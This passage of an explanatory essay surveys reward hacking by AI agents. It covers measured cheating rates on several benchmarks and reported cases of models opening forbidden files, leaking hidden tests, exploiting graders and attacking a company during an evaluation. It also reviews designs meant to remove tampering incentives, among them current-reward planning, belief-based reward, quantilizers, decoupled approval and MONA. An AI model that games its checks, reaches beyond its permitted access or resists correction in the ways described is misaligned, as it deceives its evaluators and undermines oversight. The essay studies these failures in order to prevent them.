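Part of the difference comes from what researchers count. An earlier study of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) also counts failed attempts to cheat and attempts to probe the test's infrastructure. It flags a web search if the query names the exercise, even if the search finds no solution. Phan and colleagues also count failed attempts.

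CheatBench's rates also depend on whether it counts runs or tasks. For most kinds of task, it reports the share of runs that contain an attempt to cheat, but for software engineering it reports the share of tasks in which at least one recorded run contains an attempt. If a model attempted to cheat in 10% of its runs and made five independent runs at each task, about 41% of the tasks would count as positive.

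Detection is a smaller problem when the cheating is obvious. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect cheating in programming tasks: tests the agent had not seen, a language-model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little. In Thaman's benchmark, a manual review of a sample of runs flagged by the automatic rules confirmed 94% of the flags.

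Models cheat more on harder tasks. Thaman made versions of his tasks with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution then took 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more, as one would expect if cheating becomes attractive when honest attempts often fail. The two models that had not cheated before reached 1.8% and 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%. The rate also jumped at the fifth step in a series of tasks, the first where the agent could not check its work against what the grader would measure.

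How often a model cheats can depend more on the kind of task than on the model. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of office work, where it could read a competitor's finished documents, but in only 2% of board games. An average over ten such categories therefore depends heavily on which categories the researchers chose.

Small changes in wording also have large effects. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found this in tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models on four scenarios. In one of CheatBench's chess tasks, an earlier version of the prompt told agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players". An agent might reasonably have interpreted the first prompt as allowing it to use a chess program.

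Adding "Don't cheat!" to a prompt often makes models cheat less but does not reliably stop them. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that such instructions can sometimes work well because developers have made models into "extremely rabid instruction followers". Phan and colleagues mostly left the rule out of their prompts because people who assign work seldom list every forbidden shortcut.

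An agent's behavior also depends on its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. CheatBench mainly used each developer's own harness. When Phan and colleagues switched to a general one, the average rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed because large changes cancelled out. Its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games.

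A more capable model needs fewer shortcuts but is better at finding them. On CheatBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models did and were less likely to act on the ones they found. They therefore cheated less partly because they missed more of the opportunities.

Cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheats count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if researchers discard them. The same runs would therefore put its time horizon above, below or at that length. How researchers count cheating matters for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR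 detected more cheating from it than from any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

### What the cheating is for

A cheating rate doesn't show why a model cheated. In Thaman's study, the models that reveal their reasoning explicitly gave a rationale for 72% of their exploits, and often presented the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. When o3 copied the answers in the log task, for instance, it could have been trying to please a grader or just to finish quickly. Even a model that writes about "getting a high reward" might only mean doing well, or might be repeating what it has read about AI.

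A model's actions can also contradict what it writes. In a CheatBench task that asked for a new protein, Claude Opus 5 failed seven checks and then searched for a colleague's designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at them, but its next command opened the file.

Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap. All five models in its cybersecurity tests broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When the institute later asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

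If models cheated mainly to please a grader, they should cheat less when they think the grader is checking their honesty. The late o3 checkpoint did this once it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. But on CheatBench, agents that said they suspected an honesty test did not cheat less than the others. This is evidence against a simple reward-seeking explanation of those cases, but it is weak because the tasks that made agents suspicious may also have been the ones that most tempted them to cheat.

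In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. This incident fits reward-seeking better, because METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. But their interest in the grader doesn't show whether they valued the score or had learned that understanding a scorer helps with almost any task.

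## Goals about the world instead of the score

Designers can try to build agents that have no reason to pursue their grades, whether or not today's models do. Everitt and colleagues take this approach to reward tampering. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward function would keep working as agents became more capable, so they look for objectives that give an agent nothing to gain by tampering. Their main tool is a diagram of what an agent could gain by changing each part of its world.

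### Drawing the paths to reward

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for the rewards it maximizes, and round nodes for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

The diagram helps to find instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they lead to reward. Influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. For the coding agent that repairs a login page, one path runs from its edits to the score through the program, and another runs through the results file. If the designers move the results file to a machine the agent can't reach, the arrow from the edits to the file disappears, and so does the incentive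 to overwrite it.

A diagram of this kind can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. An arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend on X, and the dependence may be zero. Leaving out the arrow asserts that Y does not directly depend on X, which may be false. If designers leave one out because they forget that the agent can email the system administrator, they will wrongly conclude that the results file is safe.

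Everitt and colleagues apply this to their grid of rocks and diamonds. Let $S_t$ be the positions of everything in the grid at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ the two parameters that set what a rock and a diamond are worth. The observed reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, and two paths lead to it from the agent's first action:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The agent can earn reward along the path through $S_2$ by moving rocks and diamonds, as the designers intended. It can also earn reward along the path through $\Theta_2$, by stepping on a parameter tile or by walking around the user who would have corrected the parameters. The user cares where the diamonds end up and has little direct interest in the parameters, so the user would lose almost nothing if a design removed the path through $\Theta_2$.

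### Planning by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in work published in 2007 on Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was for the agent to predict where each plan would lead and to score the predicted states with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. At time $k$, with $m$ as the last step, the agent's objective changes as follows:

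$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The two agents' objectives differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. Suppose a diamond is now worth 1 and a rock −1, and the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. If it brings in only the diamond, it receives 1 at every later step. If it first switches the rock parameter to 1 and then brings in everything, it receives 3. A standard agent therefore makes the switch. A current-RF agent scores that future with the present parameters and gets $1 - 2 = -1$, so it brings in only the diamond. It might do better under different present parameters, but it can't change the past, so no arrow runs from its action to $\Theta_k$.

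Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a variant of the grid. They borrowed a device from the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can change the rules by pushing the words that state them. The rule at first rewarded diamonds, but the agent could push a word to make it reward rocks instead, which were more numerous. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered this. The current-RF agent left the word alone. It collected less reward but was much better at gathering diamonds.

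The researchers gave that agent query access to the reward function, so it could look up what the current rule rewards. A standard agent learns what a state is worth only by reaching it and receiving the reward. The rule in this test had only two settings, so the agent learned one estimate for rocks and one for diamonds and used the one that matched the current rule. The researchers expect that most algorithms that plan with a learned model would be fairly easy to convert, but that algorithms without one may be harder.

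Current-RF optimization removes the agent's incentive to alter its reward function or the score that function produces. It doesn't improve the reward function, so an agent whose current function rewards rocks will gather rocks. It also doesn't address false inputs to the function.

### Resisting correction

An agent that always follows its latest reward function can undo its own work. It may push rocks into the goal area and then, after the function changes, push them out again to make room for diamonds. How it deals with this depends on whether it accounts for the coming change when it plans.

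An agent that does so has a reason to prevent the change. If its present function rewards rocks, a later version of itself that wanted diamonds would undo its work. In the diagram, this incentive is a longer path that runs through the agent's own next action:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

In the version of the grid where the parameters start out wrong, this agent stays away from the parameter tiles, but it also avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Avoiding the user counts as tampering, so the agent still tampers, but now to keep its current reward function rather than to get one that gives more reward.

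The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern everything it does later, though it may not. Orseau and Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that don't resist interruption. Such an agent doesn't distinguish a future in which it is corrected from one in which it isn't, so it has no reason to avoid the user. In the grid, it passes the user, who corrects the parameters, and it then gathers diamonds. But it has no reason to look for the user either, and if the user had been in a distant corner, it would have kept gathering rocks. It also wouldn't protect its reward function from an accident, so designers have to decide whether they are more worried about accidents or about an agent they can't correct.

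Whether an agent takes future changes to its reward function into account may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore these changes. Some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns the value of what the agent will actually do next, may naturally take them into account.

The proofs also require several arrows to be missing from the causal diagram. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not its own parameters. For the agent that anticipates changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.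 Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions will often hold only partly.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

In the grid where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, planning with the present reward function does not stop it from doing so. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the pictures move with it. If the reward function counts diamonds in view, the agent can get the maximum reward by covering its whole view with pictures and walking to the goal area. When the agent plans, its present reward function gives that predicted view the same high score, so it still gains by taping up the pictures.

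Everitt and colleagues therefore develop Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's model of the world. The agent keeps a belief state $B_t$, which summarizes the information from its past actions and observations that helps predict what it will see next. For example, $B_t$ could be a list of probabilities for where each diamond is. The reward is then $R(B_t; \Theta)$ instead of $R(O_t; \Theta)$, where $O_t$ is the latest observation. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures can remember doing so, and its beliefs about the real diamonds stay the same. It still needs observations to keep its beliefs accurate, but faking them doesn't increase its reward.

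This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent's predictive model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function uses the first number. Further training might change this representation to (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the grid had changed. The agent therefore has to plan with its present predictive model as well as its present reward function. This brings back the problem of correction, because an agent that anticipates changes to its model may resist further training. An agent that ignores those changes has no reason to resist, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

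The beliefs must also include the facts that matter for the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if they might affect what it sees later. In this grid they might, because taping up a fifth picture removes all the others and clears the lens. If the pictures were permanent and the camera were the agent's only sensor, the model could lose track of the real diamonds and still predict just as well.

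Designers can combine belief-based rewards with planning that uses the current reward function. The table applies the designs to the login page, using the original two tests as the rule, and shows whether each cheat would earn the agent full marks. The last column assumes the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly.

| Cheat | Standard agent | Present rule, scoring observations | Present rule, scoring beliefs |
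|---|---|---|---|
| Write code that accepts a single space | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite the results file | Yes | No | No |
| Give the tests a sound copy and leave the broken program in service | Yes | Yes | No |

The first row stays the same because none of these designs solves the specification problem. Everitt and colleagues also analyse only what an agent with a given objective has reason to do, not whether training would produce such an agent.

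### The easy problem and the hard problem

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem arises when designers put the calculation of utility in a box and train an agent to maximize the box's output. Such an agent will alter the box if it can. The solution is to have the agent use the current box to score every possible future as it plans, including futures in which it has altered the box. Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. The first agent maximizes whatever "the function in the utility module" is, while the second maximizes the function itself.

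He thinks designers who keep the original agent and try to patch it, for example by punishing it for tampering, will always be working against its incentives. Changing how the agent uses the box makes the patches unnecessary.

The problem is hard when nobody can build the box. Designers can write a rule that counts diamonds, but not one that computes what a person wants. They have to define the goal by reference to the person instead, through the person's feedback or a model learned from it, and the agent may be able to change what that goal refers to. For example, the assistant that gets its user hooked on games makes the user's wishes easier to satisfy and then satisfies them.

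Everitt and colleagues discuss two approaches that bear on this problem. In one, direct learning, the agent tries to discover the user's preferences $\Theta_*$, which are a hidden fact, and treats whatever the user says only as evidence about them. The agent can't change $\Theta_*$, so all it can gain from influencing the user is better evidence. In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes straight to them to find out what to collect.

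The agent's conclusions then depend on what it assumes about the evidence. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and assumes that the user tells the truth nine times out of ten. If the user says "rocks", the agent becomes 90% sure that the user wants rocks, even if the user said so only because the agent had frightened them. The agent can't learn a better assumption from experience, because it never observes the true preferences to check the user's statements against. The designers have to supply the assumption, and if they make the agent too suspicious, it will dismiss genuine corrections. Even a direct learner with the right assumption might interrogate the user by force, since that could also produce information.

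In the other approach, the agent works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting there, and then pursues that reward function in the real world. It gains nothing by pressuring the real user, because the harmless policy involves no pressure. But it may also ignore a real correction. If the user objects to damage the agent has just caused, the agent can conclude that the harmless policy would have caused no damage and led to no objection.

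Both kinds of learner can go wrong, so Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its learning process. The user could then replace the learning with a fixed reward function if it caused trouble, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

In one of Demski's examples, an agent corrupts the pointer without touching any person or sensor. An AI is supposed to do what an ideal human society would decide after long deliberation. It can't simulate such a society, so it reasons about what the society would do. It concludes that the society would build a simulation of the real world containing a copy of the AI, and that this copy could escape and take over the deliberation. The copy chooses as the AI does, so the AI can in effect choose the values it is supposed to follow, and it picks ones that are easy to satisfy. Demski suggests that the AI ignore any influence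 its choices have on its estimate of its own goals. Such an AI would resemble the agent that plans as if its reward function will never change.

He divides the delusion box problem in the same way. An agent that uses its model of the world to evaluate outcomes will stay out of a delusion box that it recognizes. But no agent has a perfect model, and the hard problem is to keep it out of situations that its model wrongly represents as success.

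### Caring about diamonds or about evaluations

Turner argues that designers go wrong as soon as they give an agent the goal of getting a good evaluation. Suppose an agent looks for the plan that some grader expects to produce the most diamonds. In Turner's view, that agent is aligned to the grader's evaluations and doesn't care about diamonds. This matters even if the agent never tampers with anything. The grader could be a formula inside the agent's own planning, or even someone hypothetical, such as an Albert Einstein who rates the plan after thinking about it for a while. The solution to Demski's easy problem doesn't help, because an agent that scores every future with an unaltered box still looks for futures that the box scores too highly.

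Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school, and two ways he might turn out. The evaluation-child cares about plans that his mother would rate as hard work, and the value-child cares about working hard. At first they behave the same. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the teacher. As the evaluation-child gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends more time around the gym. If he became intelligent enough, he might discover that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard made his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, and he would give up schoolwork to scribble them. The value-child would have no interest in the symbols, because writing them isn't hard work.

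This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. A person who chooses among three research projects while in a bad mood may misjudge one of them, but probably not disastrously. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ plans to choose from, and the top-rated plan may be rated so highly because of an enormous error. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner concludes that making grading robust enough to withstand such a search is both extremely hard and unnecessary.

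He accepts the use of grades in training, where he sees reward as a signal that reshapes the network. He proposes rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, so that it comes to value diamonds directly. He defines a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might reach for it on sight, plan to buy some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. They would still value candy if they stopped salivating. On this view, the person's brain contains no candy score that a search could push to an absurd maximum. A person who thinks about their own thinking will also try to avoid plans that would fool them, because being fooled doesn't lead to candy.

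Turner accepts that such an agent can make serious mistakes. One reader suggested that the value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the value-child would be making an error by accident and would rather avoid it, whereas the evaluation-child looks for errors.

### Is it easier to instil a value?

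In comments on Turner's essays, critics mainly objected that he compares a flawed grader with successfully instilled values. Training might instead produce a child who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. If trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for making them, it may come to value the pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it might later cover the universe in quartz. From its programmers' point of view, such an agent has still found an exploit, even though it isn't trying to fool itself.

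One critic argued that the two approaches depend on solving the same problem. To instil the right value, trainers have to notice when the agent does something for the wrong reason, or they will reinforce that reason. But trainers who can do this can also evaluate the agent's plans accurately, which gives them a robust grader. The critic thought Turner had imagined a needlessly weak grader. A good one would have access to the reasoning behind a plan and would reject plans that made the agent more intelligent without improving the grader to match. It could also leave some questions open. If nobody knows whether diamonds or sapphires are better, a grader can give the highest score to a plan for finding out, while trainers who instil a value have to decide first.

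Turner answers that the two approaches need very different amounts of accuracy. Trainers have to judge correctly only the situations that actually occur in training, and only until the agent is capable enough to protect its own values. A grader that an agent is trying to maximize must correctly rate every plan the agent might consider, because even one badly overrated plan can be disastrous. Turner also thinks that small differences in values do little harm. If a parent likes lattes and a child likes mochas, for example, the child isn't searching for ways to exploit the difference.

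The critic conceded that this part of the argument was loose, since a fairly good ability to evaluate plans might be enough to instil a value, while a safe grader might need a nearly perfect one. The disagreement seems to depend on this difference. The critic has shown that instilling values takes good judgement, but not that it takes good judgement about every conceivable plan. Turner argues plausibly that a slightly different liking for candy is harmless, but this doesn't show that training will produce only slight differences. An agent that values pictures of diamonds will pursue them as capably as another agent pursues diamonds. Near the end of the exchange, a defender of Turner's view agreed that instilling values wasn't obviously more promising, but still favoured it on balance.

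Turner also thinks the timing of rewards could help. If an agent comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, later updates may do little to make it care about reward instead. Demski tentatively disagrees, because he suspects that a deep network contains all the candidate motives from the start, so the order of the evidence matters little. He adds that feedback can't count against a model that correctly represents where the feedback comes from, because that model predicts the feedback at least as well as any other. Turner's suggestion is harder to apply to language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

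### Counterparts in language-model training

Everitt and colleagues left turning their designs into practical algorithms as a next step, and standard language model training doesn't follow those designs closely. Policy gradient training doesn't require the model to imagine several futures and score them with a reward function. Everitt and colleagues warn that an algorithm that learns from rewards step by step can learn to tamper if the trained model can predict what tampering would achieve. Running the tests in a separate container keeps the grader out of the agent's reach but doesn't change the agent's incentives.

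Best-of-$n$ sampling comes closest to planning by the present reward function, because the system uses its current reward model to choose among candidate answers. The reward model only scores the answers' text, which can't alter it, so the easy problem doesn't arise. But the system still selects answers that the reward model overrates. Although Turner's argument is about an agent's motives and this selection happens outside the language model, the effect on the chosen answer is similar.

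Belief-based reward would work very differently from the usual graders, which score files or text. To reward a model for what it believes about its work, developers would have to read its beliefs from its internal activity. Training keeps changing the model, so they would also have to make sure a pattern of activity that meant "the page is secure" last week still meant that.

Ordinary training is closest in form to Turner's proposal, because the scores only adjust the policy and the finished model can work without a grader. One of Turner's defenders gives the example of an agent that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. The agent's policy could contain the instructions for a backflip without any model of the people who judged its attempts. Even the critic who defended graders expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals of this kind.

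But this kind of training can also produce a model more like the evaluation-child. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, usually kept or broke its promise based on what it had learned about its grader. A prompt can also give a model an evaluation to pursue after training. A user who tells a coding agent to get the highest possible score on a benchmark has asked it to optimize a grader, whatever values its training instilled.

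## Protecting the grader and limiting the search

When people ask an AI system for a high score, the grader has to stay reliable while the system tries to get one. Developers can prevent the system from tampering with the grader, or accept that the grader has faults and limit how far optimization can exploit them.

### Grading a clean copy

Suppose the developers of the login page want to stop the agent from editing its tests or results file. When the agent finishes, they copy the page's code to a second machine that the agent has never used. That machine runs its own copy of the original tests on the code and stores the score where the agent can't write. Changes the agent made to the tests on the first machine have no effect, because the developers copy only the code they asked for. The agent could still submit a sound page and leave the broken one in service, unless the developers deploy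 the graded copy.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that works this way. An agent has between 4 and 18 hours for each of the 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. It can test its work on some provided cases. When it submits, the system keeps only the files the task asked for, freezes them and grades them on a separate offline machine. That machine also holds hidden cases, which the agent can neither read nor query. Before accepting a task, the team tested it by telling agents to maximize their scores without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code.

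Fourteen models then ran 2,912 trials, and Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the evaluation in 38 trials (1.3%). Tampering with the grader never raised a score. One model edited a program that collected its changes so that the program would hide edits outside the permitted files, but the grader used its own clean copy of the source. Another model tried and failed to reconstruct the hidden answers by guessing the numbers that had generated them.

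Eight exploits earned a reward until reviewers set their scores to zero. In six, the agent had to write a program that turns drawings of unfamiliar parts into 3D models, but it submitted one that returned stored copies of the public examples. The other two used memory outside the task's permitted workspace. None of the eight involved tampering with the grader.

The 1.3% figure includes only trials in which the agent's commands showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the work, and it excludes eleven borderline cases. The tasks also had no planted shortcuts, unlike those in CheatBench, where cheating rates were far higher. Cole and colleagues caution that finding no attempts by a model doesn't prove there were none.

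### What hidden cases add

Hidden test cases, unlike isolation, improve the grading rule somewhat, because an agent can't tailor its work to cases it hasn't seen. In seven trials, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote special shortcuts for functions in the public material, and all seven failed the hidden checks. On software tasks, one in seven attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden ones.

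On the 21 tasks where the team could compare scores on the provided and hidden cases, scores were 18 points higher on the provided ones. Much of this gap is probably due to honest error. In two of the tasks, the hidden cases were deliberately drawn from a different setting, and without those two the gap was 12 points.

If developers use hidden cases to score training runs, the model can gradually learn what the cases tend to contain, because every score carries some information about them. The models in OWE-Bench weren't trained on its hidden scores, so the benchmark doesn't show how well hidden cases remain effective when models are trained on the scores.

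Isolating agents seems to reduce their capability very little. OWE-Bench cut agents off from the live internet and gave them a search tool for a saved copy of the web. When five models ran every task with and without this tool, their average reward differed by only 0.003 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable. The larger drawback is that agents can't find out how their work will really perform. When asked to forecast their hidden scores, they guessed 21 points too high on average.

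### Graders that agents could reach

Many benchmarks have had weaker isolation. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit evaluations. It scored about 100% on six of eight influential benchmarks without solving any tasks, which the researchers blamed on a systemic failure of isolation. The result shows how much an agent built to cheat could have gained, but not how often ordinary agents had cheated.

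*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing faulty online services while simulated users kept sending traffic to those services. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 found by itself a flaw in the environment that let it run its own code on the grading machine. The designers had left required submission criteria out of the task, and the agent attacked the grader instead of making the repair. Putting a grader on a separate machine is therefore not enough if the agent can still influence that machine.

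A clean copy is also less useful when the target is the state of a running service. The grader in Incident-Arena measures the live service for three minutes after the agent stops. It also restarts the affected part, or triggers the fault again, to see whether the repair lasts. To test whether a false report could pass these checks, Fu and colleagues modified one task so that an outside process brought the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 trials the agent reported a successful repair, and the grader rejected all 11. These were probably honest mistakes, since each agent had run a test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned.

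### Sampling from the better ordinary actions

Isolation can't help when an agent submits its work properly and the grader scores it too highly. One response is to search less hard for high scores. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers. It gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better ordinary actions instead of looking for the best possible one.

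A quantilizer needs a base distribution $\gamma$, which describes how often a person or a trusted system would take each action. It ranks these actions by their proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and samples from them in their usual proportions. Ignoring ties, the probability that it takes action $a$ is

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

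No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour, so if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as large.

Suppose one in a million ordinary trading plans would crash the market, and that these plans also have the highest scores. A maximizer would certainly choose one of them. The table shows what a quantilizer would do if scores followed a normal distribution.

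| Top fraction sampled | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Going from the top 10% to the top 0.1% nearly doubles the gain in score and makes a crash 100 times as likely. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar bound, since it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely. A KL penalty, however, may barely increase when a very rare answer becomes far more likely.

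But a quantilizer can't use a strategy that nobody would ordinarily try, however good it is. The bound also gives little protection if the base distribution often includes cheating. Suppose the base is a language model that cheats in 14% of its attempts, about the highest rate Thaman measured on his standard tasks, and that the cheating attempts score highest. The top 10% of attempts would then all involve cheating.

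Planning one step at a time also weakens the bound. If a quantilizer chooses each of 20 actions separately from the top 10%, some sequences could become $10^{20}$ times as likely as before, so it has to rank whole plans instead. Even then, the tests, the rule and the recorded score keep all their faults, and the agent only optimizes against them less strongly.

### Approval for an action not taken

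Designers can also have the agent describe each action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent acts. A tampering action can't corrupt its own score, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. But the supervisor would have to answer before every step, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical.

Their method, decoupled approval, gives similar protection without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. The policy gradient update then becomes

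$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \tilde{d} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\tilde{d}$ is the approval that reaches the agent after $a$ has had its chance to corrupt it.

Suppose an agent chooses between an honest repair, which the supervisor scores at 1, and tampering, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. The agent currently does each half the time. In standard training, the repair earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the update favours tampering. With decoupled approval, tampering adds 10 to half of the scores, whichever action the supervisor was asked about. The average score is therefore 6 for questions about the repair and 5 for questions about tampering. The repair still leads by 1, so the update favours it. The supervisor doesn't have to notice the tampering or even know that it is possible.

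Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, the simulated world with the two blocks. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The approval in these experiments came from a program that always judged actions correctly. The protection can also depend on small details, since a decoupled agent based on Q-learning ended up tampering when the researchers left out a correction for how often it asked about each action.

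The bonus of 10 in the example cancels only on average, so a large bonus would make individual updates noisier and probably slow learning. It also cancels only because it applies equally to every question. If a personal assistant gets its user hooked on games, the user's approval rises for games in particular, and decoupling doesn't remove that advantage.

The method also relies on the supervisor's judgement. Because the agent looks only one step ahead, the supervisor has to foresee the long-term consequences of each action, and the agent will learn any mistakes the supervisor makes.

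### Approval before the results are in

An agent can also take an early action that makes a later one easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. The title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method developed at Google DeepMind. At each step $i$, the agent learns to maximize

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can take as long as necessary over the estimate but mustn't base it on what the action actually led to. A high score later on therefore can't reinforce the action that prepared the way for it.

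In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and the grader judged the code partly by those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

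In a simplified version, weak and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1, but the code that follows earns 1 with weak tests and only 0.6 on average with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours weak tests because their total is 2, against 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA ignores the reward for the code when it updates the test-writing step. If the overseer thinks thorough tests will be more useful, training favours them. If the overseer can't tell the difference, both kinds earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model towards weak tests, even if nobody had noticed that incentive.

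The method also prevented hacking in two other settings. In one, ordinary training taught a model to hide loan applicants' nationality in its notes so that a monitor wouldn't find it. In the other, an agent in a grid blocked a camera so that it could score twice. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer can't understand. AlphaGo's surprising move at first looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks were still limited. That was well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and developers might now weigh those risks differently.

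MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a flattering answer that the grader likes. The agent can also still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. How much MONA prevents depends on what counts as a step. If a coding agent's whole day of work is one step, the agent can set up and exploit a hack within it, but if every command is a step, the overseer may have hundreds to judge. MONA also only removes an incentive from training, so a model might still hack its reward out of habits it acquired elsewhere.

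### Whether more checks help

All these methods still depend on a fallible judge, so developers often add more judges, such as a second model that reviews the agent's work or a monitor that reads its reasoning. Critics object that these are just more graders. If training uses all their verdicts, together they form one complicated grader, and optimization will select whatever gets past it. Developers can keep fixing the flaws they find, but they have limited human judgement to train the checks with, while the optimization keeps getting stronger.

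Courts and auditors make mistakes, so societies combine several of them and add appeals and occasional inspections. Similarly, checks on an AI system don't have to catch every cheat, as long as cheating has a lower expected score than honest work. In the login example, honest repairs succeeded 60% of the time and the cheat always did. One check that catches 30% of cheats lowers the cheat's expected score to 0.7, still above the 0.6 for an honest repair. A second such check lowers it to 0.49 if the two checks' errors are independent, which makes the honest repair the better choice.

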